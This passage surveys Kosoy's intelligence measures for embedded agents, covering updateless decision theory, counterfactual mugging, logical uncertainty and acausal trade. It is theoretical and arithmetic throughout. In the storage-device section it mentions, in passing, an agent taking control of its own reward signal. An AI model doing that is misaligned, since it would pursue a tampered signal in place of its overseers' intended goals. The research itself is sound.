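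Kosoy defended this result on the grounds that a one-boxing program would be a fluke the predictor couldn't have foreseen, so it would find the box empty and gain nothing. Kosoy also argued that the process is supposed to maximize intelligence, not utility. A predictor could just as well reward universes for containing unintelligent programs, and nobody would find it paradoxical if intelligence then lowered utility. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends two-boxing in a related way for a version with two transparent boxes. It argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one leaves with a million.

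The defense is coherent, but it no longer scores a program by the value of the decision to install it. A programmer whom the predictor expects to install a one-boxing program finds $1 million in the box, while a programmer who follows the metatickle score finds nothing. The 2014 post returns to scoring the decision, but values it by updateless decision theory. It rejects the evidential score for roughly the reasons that count against evidential decision theory.

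### Decisions in sequence

All of Kosoy's scores concern a single decision, made at step t. Everitt, Leike and Hutter instead consider an agent inside the world that acts again and again. The world has a hidden state, which can influence the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent learns about this state from everything it has seen and done so far, but decision theories differ over what its next choices reveal:

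- A causal agent does not treat them as evidence.
- An action-evidential agent treats its next action as evidence.
- A policy-evidential agent also treats its later plans as evidence, including plans for situations that may never arise.

Evidential and causal agents choose differently in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. When they meet a kitten, 80% of infected agents pet it, compared with 20% of healthy ones. Petting is worth 1 and the illness is worth −10. Both evidential agents refuse to pet the kitten, because they expect −7 if they do and −2 if they don't. But petting is only evidence of infection, not a cause of it, so refusing doesn't make them less likely to be infected. The same mistake gave the unicorns' program its high score. A causal agent expects −4 from petting and −5 from refusing, so it pets the kitten.

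In a longer version, the agent can first pay 4 for a doctor to remove the parasite. If it doesn't, it may meet a kitten. The action-evidential agent expects about −4.3 without the doctor, so it pays. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets, and it takes that plan as evidence of good health, which lowers its estimate of the probability that it is infected from 50% to about 35%. It therefore expects about −3.5 without the doctor, so it doesn't pay.

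Causal agents do worse in the variants of Newcomb's problem. In one variant, the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, and the agent may first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the contract comes before the prediction, the causal agent signs, because it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without. Both evidential agents refuse, since they intend to one-box anyway and expect $990,000. The causal agent pays $300,000 to commit itself to one-boxing, which confirms that it objects to one-boxing only after the prediction.

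In another variant, the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. Looking is free, but both evidential agents avoid it. Once they know what is in the box, their choice is no longer evidence about it, so they would take both. Before the game starts, the policy-evidential agent values looking and then taking one box at $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. It can't use that plan, because after seeing the million it would want the extra $1,000. Everitt and colleagues accept only plans that the agent would still want to follow at every later step. Updateless decision theory drops this requirement and has the agent keep to the plan that looked best at the start.

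## Updateless decision theory and the value of an action

An agent that sticks to the plan that looked best at the start will sometimes have to do something that no longer benefits it. Vladimir Nesov gave the standard example in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. A few months later, Wei Dai used the example there to test the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT).

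### Paying after the coin has landed

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes Omega, an honest being that can predict what anyone would do in any situation. Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the player for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would pay after tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the player knows the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0.

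A player who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract with a penalty for refusing to pay. Nesov rules this out by having the player first hear of the game after the toss. Nesov also stipulates that if the universe has many branches, the coin lands tails in almost all of them, so the player can't justify paying as a way to benefit copies in branches where it lands heads.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads, and it isn't evidence that it did. UDT recommends paying. Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) explains why an agent that can make commitments in advance would still need UDT. An agent with limited computing power can't think through every useful commitment at the time of its creation,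 so UDT has it act later as though it had already made them.

People who replied to Nesov disagreed about whether paying is rational. One asked the player to imagine the other outcome, in which Omega says it would have handed over $10,000 but predicted a refusal. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the kind of person who pays, and that kind of person pays when the coin lands tails. Another objected that the player isn't facing two equally likely outcomes, because the coin has already landed. Both are right about the money, but they disagree about whether to judge the payment or the policy that leads to it.

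The case for paying doesn't depend on being willing to gamble. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 for certain, and people who always refuse gain nothing. Even so, someone who has seen the coin could keep the $100 without changing what Omega predicted they would do if it had landed the other way. Defenders of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem similarly argue that taking the second box doesn't change the prediction.

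The $4,950 also depends on the prior. In one reply, a second being gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If the player will meet this being with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Abram Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the story starts after the coin has landed tails. Anyone applying UDT to it has to construct an earlier prior in which both sides were equally likely.

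### Dai's programs

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent as a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z. Every program that calls S with input X would receive Y. The choice would also affect programs that never call S but contain something logically equivalent, such as a differently written routine that always gives the same output as S.

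Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's program, S, somewhere inside it. An agent that doesn't know which program its universe is can assign a probability to each candidate and a utility to each way the candidate might run. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility across all candidates.

Dai writes the mugging as a short program of this kind. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S pays. If it lands heads, the program calls a routine that predicts S's choice and adds $10,000 if the predicted choice is to pay. (Dai swaps heads and tails.) With a perfect predictor, paying leaves the agent with nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing always leaves it with $100.

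If the predictor is imperfect, the agent has to examine the prediction routine. Paying costs $50 on average, since the agent pays only in the tails case. Each percentage point that paying adds to the probability of a favorable prediction is also worth $50 on average. The agent should therefore pay if doing so raises that probability by more than one percentage point.

This procedure never explicitly updates probabilities. When S receives an input, some candidate programs may never call S with that input or depend on its output in any other way. These programs run the same way whatever S does, so S can ignore them without setting their probabilities to 0.

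Dai shows that an updateless agent can still behave as if it learns from what it observes. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red and is scored on its accuracy. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls. That is 1/2 at first, then 4/9 after a red ball or 5/9 after a white one. An agent that updated its beliefs in the usual way would give the same answers.

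Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time, which can fail when copies of a program have to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, and they gain $10 only if one outputs A and the other B. A copy that considers only its own output has no reason to prefer either letter. Dai's revision of 2010 instead chooses a complete rule, such as "A for input 1, B for input 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of such a rule f as

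EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

The sum is over the ways E that the candidate programs might run. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the best rule before it looks at any input, then applies that rule to whatever input it receives. Both copies make the same calculation and break ties the same way, so they choose the same rule and coordinate.

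### What the Legg–Hutter measure shares with UDT

UDT judges whole policies from the prior, and it counts the effects of a choice wherever something computes or predicts that choice. An agent needs both ideas to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) uses the second idea to summarize a related theory, in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation.

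| How the agent decides | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Updates first, treats predictions as fixed | Two boxes | Refuses |
| Judges policies from the prior, treats predictions as fixed | Two boxes | Refuses |
| Updates first, counts its effect on predictions | One box | Refuses |
| Judges policies from the prior, counts its effect on predictions | One box | Pays |

The agent in the third row refuses because, after seeing tails, it assigns heads a probability of 0. Its influence on Omega's prediction therefore adds nothing to the expected value of paying.

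Υ already evaluates policies from the prior, since it averages over environments before the policy has observed anything. AIXI updates its beliefs after each observation, but it still follows the policy that had the highest expected value under the prior.

That agreement depends on the same restriction that keeps Newcomb's problem out of Υ. In Wyeth and Hutter's formula for the value of a policy, the policy determines only the probabilities of its own actions, so it can influence the environment only through actions it actually takes.

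No such environment can reproduce the mugging. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for nothing, so an agent that would pay after tails has the same history as one that would refuse, and the environment must give both the same expected reward. If that reward is c dollars, the expected gain is 0.5c − 50 for the agent that would pay and 0.5c for the agent that would refuse, so the agent that would refuse expects $50 more whatever c is.

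The extended environments of Alexander and colleagues can reproduce it because they take the agent's policy as an input. A universe that runs the program as part of its physics has no such input. Its laws and starting state determine which program the machine contains and what that program does, so it is unclear what it would mean for the program to have done something else.

### Supposing that a program did something else

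Suppose a deterministic program A does not pay. The statement "A pays" is then mathematically false, like "7 × 8 = 54", and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement. "If A pays, it gains a million dollars" and "If A pays, it loses everything" are therefore both true, so neither helps to decide whether A should have paid.

This can also mislead an agent that reasons about its own code. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent has to choose between $5 and $10. If it proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 would give it nothing. It may therefore take the $5, which makes the first proof correct.

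One solution is to evaluate the options before working out what the program does. Someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of π can reasonably think it equally likely to be odd or even, although only one answer is consistent with mathematics. Doubt about facts that follow from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. Dai's theory needs probabilities for these facts, but Dai left assigning them to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" and described the problem as open.

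*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, Kosoy's post of February 2014, fills this gap with a method that Benja Fallenstein had proposed earlier. It starts from a formal system F, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof, and assigns probabilities as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin for every sentence that F can express, and call the sentence true if the coin lands heads.
2. Pick a number D, the "depth of analysis". If the results contain a contradiction of length D or less, toss all the coins again.
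3. Repeat until no such contradiction remains. The probability of a sentence s, written P_D(s), is the probability that s comes out true.

For example, suppose three coin flips decide whether the sentences X, Y and "if X then Y" are true. There are eight equally likely cases. If the only contradiction short enough to count is that X and "if X then Y" are true but Y is false, seven cases remain. Y is true in four of them, so its probability rises from 50% to 57%.

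As D increases, the method takes more mathematics into account. Once D is large enough, any sentence F can prove has probability 1, and any sentence F can refute has probability 0. Sentences longer than D stay at 1/2, because they can't be part of a contradiction of length D or less.

Kosoy also needs expected values for utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. For each k, Kosoy takes the probability of the sentence "the k-th binary digit of the utility is 1" and multiplies it by 2^(−k). The expected utility is the sum of these products. If nothing is known about any digit, it is 1/2.

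### The greatest depth at which an action remains possible

At depth D, the value of an output c for a program A is the expected utility given that A produces c:

V_D(c) = E_D(U | "A produces c").

This value is defined only when "A produces c" has a probability above 0. At a great enough depth D, the method rules out every output except the one A actually produces. Kosoy therefore evaluates each of the other outputs at the greatest depth where it is still possible. The actual output is possible at every depth, so its value is the limit as D grows.

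Suppose A can output 0, for a utility of 0.25, or 1, for a utility of 0.75. Suppose also that connecting each output with its utility takes a contradiction of 200 symbols, and that A actually outputs 0, but refuting "A outputs 1" takes a million symbols. (These lengths are invented.) The values are then approximately as follows.

| Depth D | Value of output 0 | Value of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
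| 200 to 999,999 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 or more | 0.25 | Undefined |

Output 1 keeps the value of 0.75 that it had just before it was refuted. The method therefore shows that A made the worse choice, even though A would have had to be a different program to produce the other output.

The same calculation applies to the mugging if the predictor works by running A. A short argument shows that if A pays after tails, the predictor's copy also pays, and Omega hands over the $10,000 after heads. Working out whether A pays may take much longer. Kosoy notes that, for the same reason, the method also gives the natural values in a simple model of Newcomb's problem.

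In the comments on Kosoy's post, one reader asked whether stopping just before the program's output becomes provable has desirable properties in general. Kosoy answered that it gives the right result in simple examples like the one with two outputs. These examples work, though, because the consequences of each output are easier to derive than the output itself.

A very simple program can reverse that order. Suppose A is the single instruction "return 0", so that refuting "A produces 1" takes only 50 symbols. Output 1 then gets the value it had at depth 49, about 0.50, when nothing connected it with any particular utility. If output 0 actually leads to a utility of 0.375 and output 1 to 0.25, the method ranks output 1 above output 0 even though it is worse.

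The method also compares outputs at different depths, so it judges each output with a different amount of mathematics. *Open problem thin logical priors* poses the stricter problem of finding a computable prior that contains a fixed set of logical facts but still gives sensible answers about what would follow from each choice. How to be updateless about logical facts in this sense remains open.

### Convergence and self-trust

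F can neither prove nor refute some sentences, and their probabilities might never settle as D grows. One commenter argued that they don't. The contradiction in the example with X and Y raised the probability of Y from 50% to 57%. A similar contradiction, with "if X then not Y", would lower it again. Another unused sentence can always take the place of X, so the probability could keep changing by significant amounts forever.

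Kosoy replied that if no axiom concerns Y, then its truth and falsehood are nearly symmetrical at every depth, so the probability should stay close to 1/2. That seems right if the two kinds of contradiction appear at nearly the same depth, but neither side had a proof for sentences in general. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified version of another probability assignment, which Demski proposed in 2012 and which a computer can approximate ever more closely.

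Kosoy also guessed that if F can prove a claim for each number separately, the probability that the claim holds for all numbers should approach 1, even if F can't prove the general statement. A commenter cited a result by Will Sawin that if the probabilities converge and those of all true statements of this kind approach 1, the probabilities of some true statements of a more complex kind must approach 0.

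These problems matter less for the value of an action. Kosoy points out that convergence isn't an issue when the utility function is computable. F can then determine each digit of the utility that follows from the program's real output. The value of any other output comes from a finite depth, so it doesn't require a limit.

Commenters also raised the problem of self-trust, and Kosoy conceded that the method doesn't solve it. A program that improves itself has to decide whether to rely on its successor's conclusions. If both reason in F, the program needs a guarantee that whatever F proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system like F can prove "if F proves s, then s is true" only for sentences s that it can already prove. Kosoy expects the difficulty to return in the choice of F, because a program may be unable to make full use of F in its own reasoning.

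In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) approach the problem through agents that maximize expected utility and don't need to prove that their actions will succeed. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such agents, including those that follow one of several versions of UDT, would preserve their own properties over time.

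### Kosoy's earlier limit on running time

Kosoy's first attempt, in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013), limits running time instead of the length of contradictions. It uses two programs that predict the utility of a universe. Both receive the universe's laws and the outcomes of all its random events, and must finish within time T. One also receives the program Q that the machine contains at step t. Each program has the lowest average squared error possible within its limits.

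Kosoy then looks at how much the information about Q raises the estimated utility. Suppose it takes 100 steps to work out the consequences of Q, but 10,000 steps to derive from the laws that the machine will contain Q. With a limit of 10 steps, neither predictor can do anything useful with its information. With a limit of 1,000, only the predictor given the information about Q can take its consequences into account. With a limit of 100,000, the other predictor can derive that the machine will contain Q, so the extra information makes no difference.

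The gain is therefore greatest at an intermediate time, T*, when Q is still hard to predict but its consequences are not. T* serves much the same purpose as the greatest depth at which an output remains possible. Both predictors already have the universe's laws, so the information about Q is also less likely to raise the estimate merely by being evidence of pink unicorns.

Kosoy thought the gains of different programs could not be meaningfully compared, which ruled them out as scores. The 2013 post instead calls Q maximally intelligent if, at T*, no other program would have a higher estimated utility in the sort of universe that gives rise to Q. This criterion uses Q both as the program being judged and to determine the sort of universe in which it is judged. Kosoy had not shown that any program meets the criterion, which also does not rank the programs that fail it. Kosoy suggested a possible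 score for those programs but was not sure it was the right one.

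## The two updateless measures of 2014

Kosoy's 2013 criterion could identify a maximally intelligent program but could not rank the others. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* scores every program by applying the method for valuing actions to the choice of program. In March 2014, a few weeks after publishing this first updateless measure, Kosoy listed four faults in it and proposed a second. The two measures can rank programs in opposite orders when some possible universes don't contain the program.

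### How long to trust the hardware

Both measures use the innate model N, the programmer's assumptions about the hardware. Kosoy's 2013 version had a sharp cut-off: universes that broke N before step t dropped out, and the others kept their full weight. The first updateless measure makes the cut-off gradual. A hypothesis H is a program that generates the states of a universe, and its weight is

2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)).

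L(H) is the length of H in bits, and t(H) is the number of steps for which its universe obeys N. The positive number t sets the timescale over which the programmer expects N to hold.

Suppose H is 10 bits long, its universe obeys N for 5 steps, and t is 10. The first factor is 1/1,024 and the second is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.393, so the weight is about 0.00038. If the universe obeyed N forever, the weight would be about 0.00098, and if it broke N at the first step, the weight would be 0. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives probabilities.

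The second factor is the probability that a random cut-off time, exponentially distributed with mean t, comes before the universe breaks N. In the earlier example, the sharp cut-off with t = 200 removed the universe in which an anvil crushed the computer after 100 steps. The exponential cut-off leaves that universe a probability of about 16%.

One reader of the February post worried about very short hypotheses that break N almost immediately, such as a universe whose states are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which might match N for a single step. Suppose this universe takes 20 bits to describe, while the real one takes 40 bits and always obeys N. The counting universe then has more weight unless t is above about a million, and each further bit in the description of the real universe doubles that threshold. Kosoy replied that t has to be large enough to suppress such hypotheses, or the agent won't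 function.

The reader also asked what happens if N describes the hardware in classical terms but the universe is quantum mechanical. A list of quantum states has a different format from a list of particle positions, so t(H) might be 0 for the correct physics. Kosoy answered that the sequence of states is the universe as described in N's vocabulary. A hypothesis therefore includes both the laws of physics and a translation into that vocabulary, and L(H) counts the bits needed for both. A hypothesis that combines quantum mechanics with an account of how large objects come to look classical reproduces the computer's ordinary behavior, so its t(H) is large.

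### The first score

The score of a program Q is

I(Q) = E_H[ E_max( U(Y(H)) | the machine in Y(H) contains Q ) ].

Y(H) is the universe that H generates, and U assigns it a utility between 0 and 1. For each hypothesis H, the inner expectation is the expected utility, assuming that H puts Q into the machine. Kosoy calculates it at the greatest depth of analysis that doesn't refute this assumption. The outer expectation averages these expected utilities over the hypotheses, using the weights above.

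Those weights don't depend on Q, so a program gets no credit for being evidence of a good universe. In the earlier example, unicorn universes have probability 0.1 whichever program is scored. The capable program scores 0.64 and the idle one 0.28, as they did under the causal score.

The first updateless measure differs from the causal score in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor has worked out from the universe's laws which program the machine will later receive, and has filled the boxes accordingly. Under the causal score, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, because the miracle changes the program but not the contents of the boxes. The first updateless measure instead supposes that the laws themselves lead to a different program, so the predictor's calculation also gives a different result, and one-boxing earns $999,000 more. This assumes, as in the previous examples, that it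 is easier to derive the supposition's consequences than to derive that it is false.

The agent with the highest Υ, AIXI, has a simple description, but Kosoy found no comparable description of the program with the highest I(Q). That program runs on hardware inside the universe, so its calculations take time and have side effects, both of which affect its score.

Kosoy recommends an N that allows for the machine's destruction. If N rules this out, an agent that discovers its own mortality will have beliefs and goals that no longer fit what it has found, which Kosoy calls a weak anvil problem. The agent may decide that the machine's "ghost" will go on behaving randomly after the machine is destroyed, and the agent's own actions would then be unpredictable.

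### Does trust have a critical value?

Kosoy conjectured that t has a critical value, t*. When t is small, universes that soon break the hardware's rules keep much of the weight, so the agent can't trust its own mind and can't deduce anything. When t is large, the agent can use what it already knows to improve its understanding, and then build on that. Kosoy expected this feedback to become possible abruptly at t*, making I(Q) non-smooth there, as in a phase transition. Kosoy suggested setting t to t* to keep the built-in assumptions as weak as possible.

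The conjecture fails as stated for any single program. The score is the ratio of two sums over hypotheses. Each term changes smoothly with t, at a rate of at most 2^(−L(H))/(2.718t), and the sum of these bounds is finite. Similar bounds hold for the higher derivatives, so both sums and their ratio are smooth.

The best program can still change abruptly as t increases. In the example with the 20-bit and 40-bit universes, suppose a learning program earns 0.9 in the universe that lasts and 0.1 in the one that soon breaks N, while a fixed routine earns 0.5 in both. The routine scores higher until t reaches about a million, after which the learner does. A version of the conjecture about the ranking might therefore be true, though the critical value of t would depend on the programs and hypotheses.

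### Four faults

In March, Kosoy listed the first measure's dependence on t among its faults. Nobody knows how to determine the right value of t, and the ranking in the example above depends on it.

A second fault is that the measure isn't fully updateless. The factor involving t(H) shifts the prior towards universes that obey N, as if someone had already observed the hardware working. Kosoy had acknowledged in February that the measure was "partially updated".

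The measure also mishandles problems in which the agent has to consider a universe that doesn't contain it. Such a universe breaks N at once, so t(H) and the universe's weight are both 0. Kosoy had noticed this in February too, along with an exception for quantum physics. If N describes the universe by a wavefunction and U averages over its branches, branches without the agent still count, because they belong to the same universe as the branches that contain it.

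Kosoy's remaining objection concerns an agent that discovers a violation of N, however small, at a very early time. The only feature of the violations that affects the weight is when the first one occurs, so a universe where one memory cell flips at step 3 and the machine then works perfectly has the same t(H) as one where the machine dissolves at step 3. If the first universe takes 60 bits to describe and the second 40, the second has about a million times the weight. An agent that learned of the flipped cell would have no reason to trust its memory or reasoning afterwards.

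Kosoy compares this agent to a Boltzmann brain, a brain with false memories formed by a chance arrangement of matter. In February, Kosoy had argued that the measure handles ordinary Boltzmann brains well. Locating one in a vast universe takes a long description, so hypotheses in which the agent is one have little weight. But that argument doesn't help an agent whose hardware has already deviated from the rules. The danger is greatest when N specifies too much. For example, if N described a human brain down to its elementary particles, and the person turned out to be a computer simulation accurate only to the level of molecules, N would have been false from the start.

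### An ideal universe and a physical one

The second measure scores a program q by

I(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ U(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q ] ] | N ].

The symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | An ideal universe, coded as an infinite sequence of numbers, in which the hardware always obeys N |
| T | A random program that generates X |
| Q(X(T)) | The code that the ideal machine contains, for example in its memory at time 0 |
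| Y | The physical universe, also an infinite sequence of numbers, which need not obey N or contain the hardware |
| D | A random program that generates Y |
| U | A computable function that gives any physical universe a utility between 0 and 1 |
| E_T[ … \| N ] | The average over T under the Solomonoff measure, restricted to programs compatible with N |
| E_D | The average over D under the Solomonoff measure, with no restriction |
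| E_L | The expectation under logical uncertainty, on the supposition that T puts q into the ideal machine |

In the first measure, a single hypothesis H determines both which program the machine receives and what that program achieves. UDT separates the algorithm that makes the decision, here the process that creates the agent, from the universe the decision affects. The second measure uses T for the creating process and D for the universe. T can be any process that ends with a program in the machine, so it need not involve a programmer.

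Splitting H in two removes t from the formula, because the ideal hardware obeys N forever. It also leaves the prior over physical universes unconditioned. Kosoy's follow-up post, *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood*, describes this as averaging over universes in which the hardware cannot break, while evaluating the utility in a different universe without that constraint.

T and D are drawn separately, and nothing that happens in X can cause anything in Y. They can still be linked, as Dai's programs are. If Y contains a factory that loads software into computers, and T is a good model of the process that led the factory to choose that software, then supposing that T produces q implies something about what the factory's computers will do. The computers in Y are imperfect realizations of the ideal machine, since they can overheat, lose power or be crushed by an anvil.

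The second measure deals with the anvil problem in this way, even though its ideal machine is indestructible. Suppose half of the physical universes contain an anvil that falls on the robot. A careful program spends some effort avoiding anvils and achieves 0.8 in every universe. A careless program achieves 0.9 in universes without an anvil and 0.2 in those with one. Only what happens in Y counts, so the careful program scores 0.80 and the careless one 0.55.

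The agent that finds an early violation of N is better off as well. When it discovers that it runs on a simulation or a faulty chip, it learns what kind of physical universe this realization is in. It doesn't need to conclude that reasoning has stopped working in its universe, since no physical universe had to obey N.

### Short proofs as suppositions

The second measure also replaces the method for valuing a supposition that is false. Instead of coin tosses for every sentence, it uses the lengths of proofs. For each binary digit of the utility, there are two sentences to consider:

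- If T puts q into the ideal machine, the digit is 1.
- If T puts q into the ideal machine, the digit is 0.

Someone generates random bits until the bits form a proof of one of these sentences. The probability that the digit is 1 is defined as the probability that the proof is of the first sentence. Short proofs contribute most to this probability, as short programs do to the Solomonoff measure.

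Suppose a direct argument of 40 bits leads from "T produces q" to "the digit is 1". If T actually produces some other program, a second kind of argument can prove that T doesn't produce q and, from the contradiction, derive either "the digit is 1" or "the digit is 0". If the shortest such argument takes 60 bits for each conclusion, the probability that the digit is 1 is about 0.999999. If it takes 30 bits, the probability falls to 0.5002, and the direct argument has almost no influence. A short proof of the digit's real value, found by running D, could also leave the direct argument with little influence.

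The method therefore has the same weakness as its predecessor when it is easier to prove that a program is absent than to prove what its consequences would be. The restriction to simple universes makes such cases harder to avoid, because most of the weight belongs to short programs T, and Kosoy's formula doesn't exclude the ones that quickly reveal which code they put into the machine.

*An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* discusses the underlying conjecture that a simple proof of "if A then B" indicates what would really follow from A. It considers a prior that samples sentences at random and accepts them one at a time. If "if A then B" has a simple proof, the prior will probably accept the axioms needed for it before B is sampled, so B becomes likely given A. The argument is informal, and it doesn't imply that A is likely given B.

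Proof lengths also depend on how one encodes proofs as bit strings. Kosoy wanted the choice of encoding to change lengths by at most a constant, as the choice of reference machine does for K, and reported that suitable encodings exist. A constant of 10 bits could still change the odds between the two sentences by a factor of about a thousand.

### A mugging with an absent agent

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent exists whichever way the coin lands. Suppose instead that the agent is built only if the coin lands tails, in which case Omega asks it for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after tails and, if so, gives $10,000 to a cause that the agent's utility function values.

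The two outcomes of the toss can be modeled as two universes of equal weight. Utilities have to lie between 0 and 1, so losing $100 has a utility of 0, no change has 100/10,100, or about 0.0099, and gaining $10,000 has 1.

| Program | Utility after tails | Utility after heads | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refuses | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

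Under the first measure, t(H) is 0 in the heads universe, which gives that universe a weight of 0. Only the tails column counts, so refusing ranks first. Under the second measure, both universes keep their weight of 1/2, and paying scores about 50 times as much as refusing.

The second measure's figures assume that Omega's prediction is linked to the supposition about q, for instance because Omega simulates the process that would have built the agent. If Omega guessed at random, the heads universe would have the same utility for both programs, and refusing would rank first. But as in Dai's version with an imperfect predictor, paying ranks first if it raises the probability of the $10,000 by more than one percentage point.

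The first measure depends awkwardly on t, as a small change to the story shows. Suppose that after heads the agent exists for one step before something destroys it. The heads universe then has a t(H) of 1 and a positive weight. Paying ranks first if t is below about 99.5, and refusing does if t is higher. But the agent needs a high t to trust its hardware and learn. The second measure gives paying a score of 0.5 in this case too.

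*SUDT*, on a simplified form of UDT, describes a parallel case in terms of what an agent cares about. The decision-maker is indifferent to worlds that don't contain them. When Omega appears, they choose whatever is best for the worlds in which Omega asks, so they don't pay. One could object that this choice condemns many other versions of the decision-maker.

A universe's weight and utility affect the score only through their product, so a weight of 0 has the same effect as indifference. A defender of the first measure could therefore say that its agents are indifferent to universes without them. But a programmer who cares about those universes can't express this in the first measure, because no utility function can make up for a weight of 0. In the second measure, a programmer who wants an indifferent agent can write the indifference into U. This seems a good reason to prefer the second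 measure, even for someone who would refuse to pay.

### Copies, simulations and trade

The formula for the second measure contains no rule for deciding which computer in Y is the agent. A program gets credit for everything that follows in Y from supposing that T produces it. If a thousand machines run the program, all of them count, including any faults they have. A simulation of the program on different hardware also counts, as does a person who predicts its output with pencil and paper and acts on the answer.

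To score high, a program must therefore work well as a rule for all these cases at once. In the twin problem described earlier, with U as one twin's payoff, a cooperating program scores 0.7 and a defecting one 0.3 if both twins run whatever code T produces. The payoff of 1 for defecting alone doesn't affect either score. If the second twin runs unrelated code, the supposition changes only the first twin's action, and defecting scores higher.

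Kosoy also mentions acausal trade, in which two agents that can't interact each do something for the other because each can predict what the other will do. Suppose universe A has a weight of 0.5 and contains the program, while universe B has a weight of 0.3 and doesn't. In A, the program can give up 0.1 of utility to promote something a being in B values. If that being predicts that the program will help, it will raise utility in B by 0.4, by the program's standards. Helping loses 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and gains 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the second measure ranks helping above not helping. The first measure gives B no weight, so it counts only the loss in A.

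The same arithmetic applies to threats. A being in B might lower utility there by 0.4 unless the program makes the sacrifice in A. Giving in looks better if the being threatens every program and punishes those that refuse. But a being that makes threats only when it expects them to work has no reason to threaten a program that would refuse. Whether a high-scoring program gives in depends on which kind of being has more weight. The two-universe mugging likewise leaves out beings that reward programs for refusing Omega. Neither Kosoy nor anyone else in the discussion estimated the combined effect of these cases.

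The second measure's wider scope makes utility functions harder to write. In the first measure, U could be defined in terms of the things N describes, such as the cells of a grid or the registers of a machine. In the second, U must assign a value to every possible sequence of numbers, including sequences that represent universes containing nothing N describes.

### Reading the goal from storage

Both formulas measure how well a program serves one particular utility function, U. Some utility functions make a trivial program optimal, which *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* calls the degeneracy problem. For example, if U is the share of time that a robot's arm stays still, an empty program is optimal. If U is the same for every universe, all programs tie. Kosoy's 2013 proposal did not solve this problem.

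The original measure seems to avoid the problem because rewards are part of the environment. Averaging over environments also averages over goals, so an agent that can pursue only one goal does badly in most environments. Kosoy wanted the same variety of goals without a reward signal that the agent might take control of.

Both measures of 2014 have a variant that achieves this with a storage device connected to the machine. The innate model doesn't specify what the device contains, except that at time 0 it holds a valid description of a utility function. In the second measure the description is a program u, and the score becomes

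I(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ u(Y(D); X(T)) | Q(X(T)) = q ] ] | N ].

The notation u(Y(D); X(T)) means that u comes from the storage device in the ideal universe and then scores the physical universe. Different programs T put different utility functions into storage, so the average over T is also an average over goals. The program being measured can do well only by reading its goal and working towards it. Rewriting the storage later doesn't help, because the score uses the description stored at time 0.

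Suppose the device can hold three utility functions with weights in the ratio 4:2:1. The first rewards the robot for keeping its arm still, and the others reward more demanding tasks.

| Program | Arm still | Second task | Third task | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Reads its goal and pursues it | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The idle program scores higher when the only goal is to keep the arm still, because the other program has to move a little to read the storage. It scores lower once the other tasks are included, but this depends on the weights. Trivial utility functions tend to have short descriptions, and if functions like the still-arm goal carried more than about 92% of the weight, the idle program would score higher again. The storage device therefore reduces the degeneracy problem but doesn't rule it out, much as the weights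 in Υ leave open how much easy environments should count.

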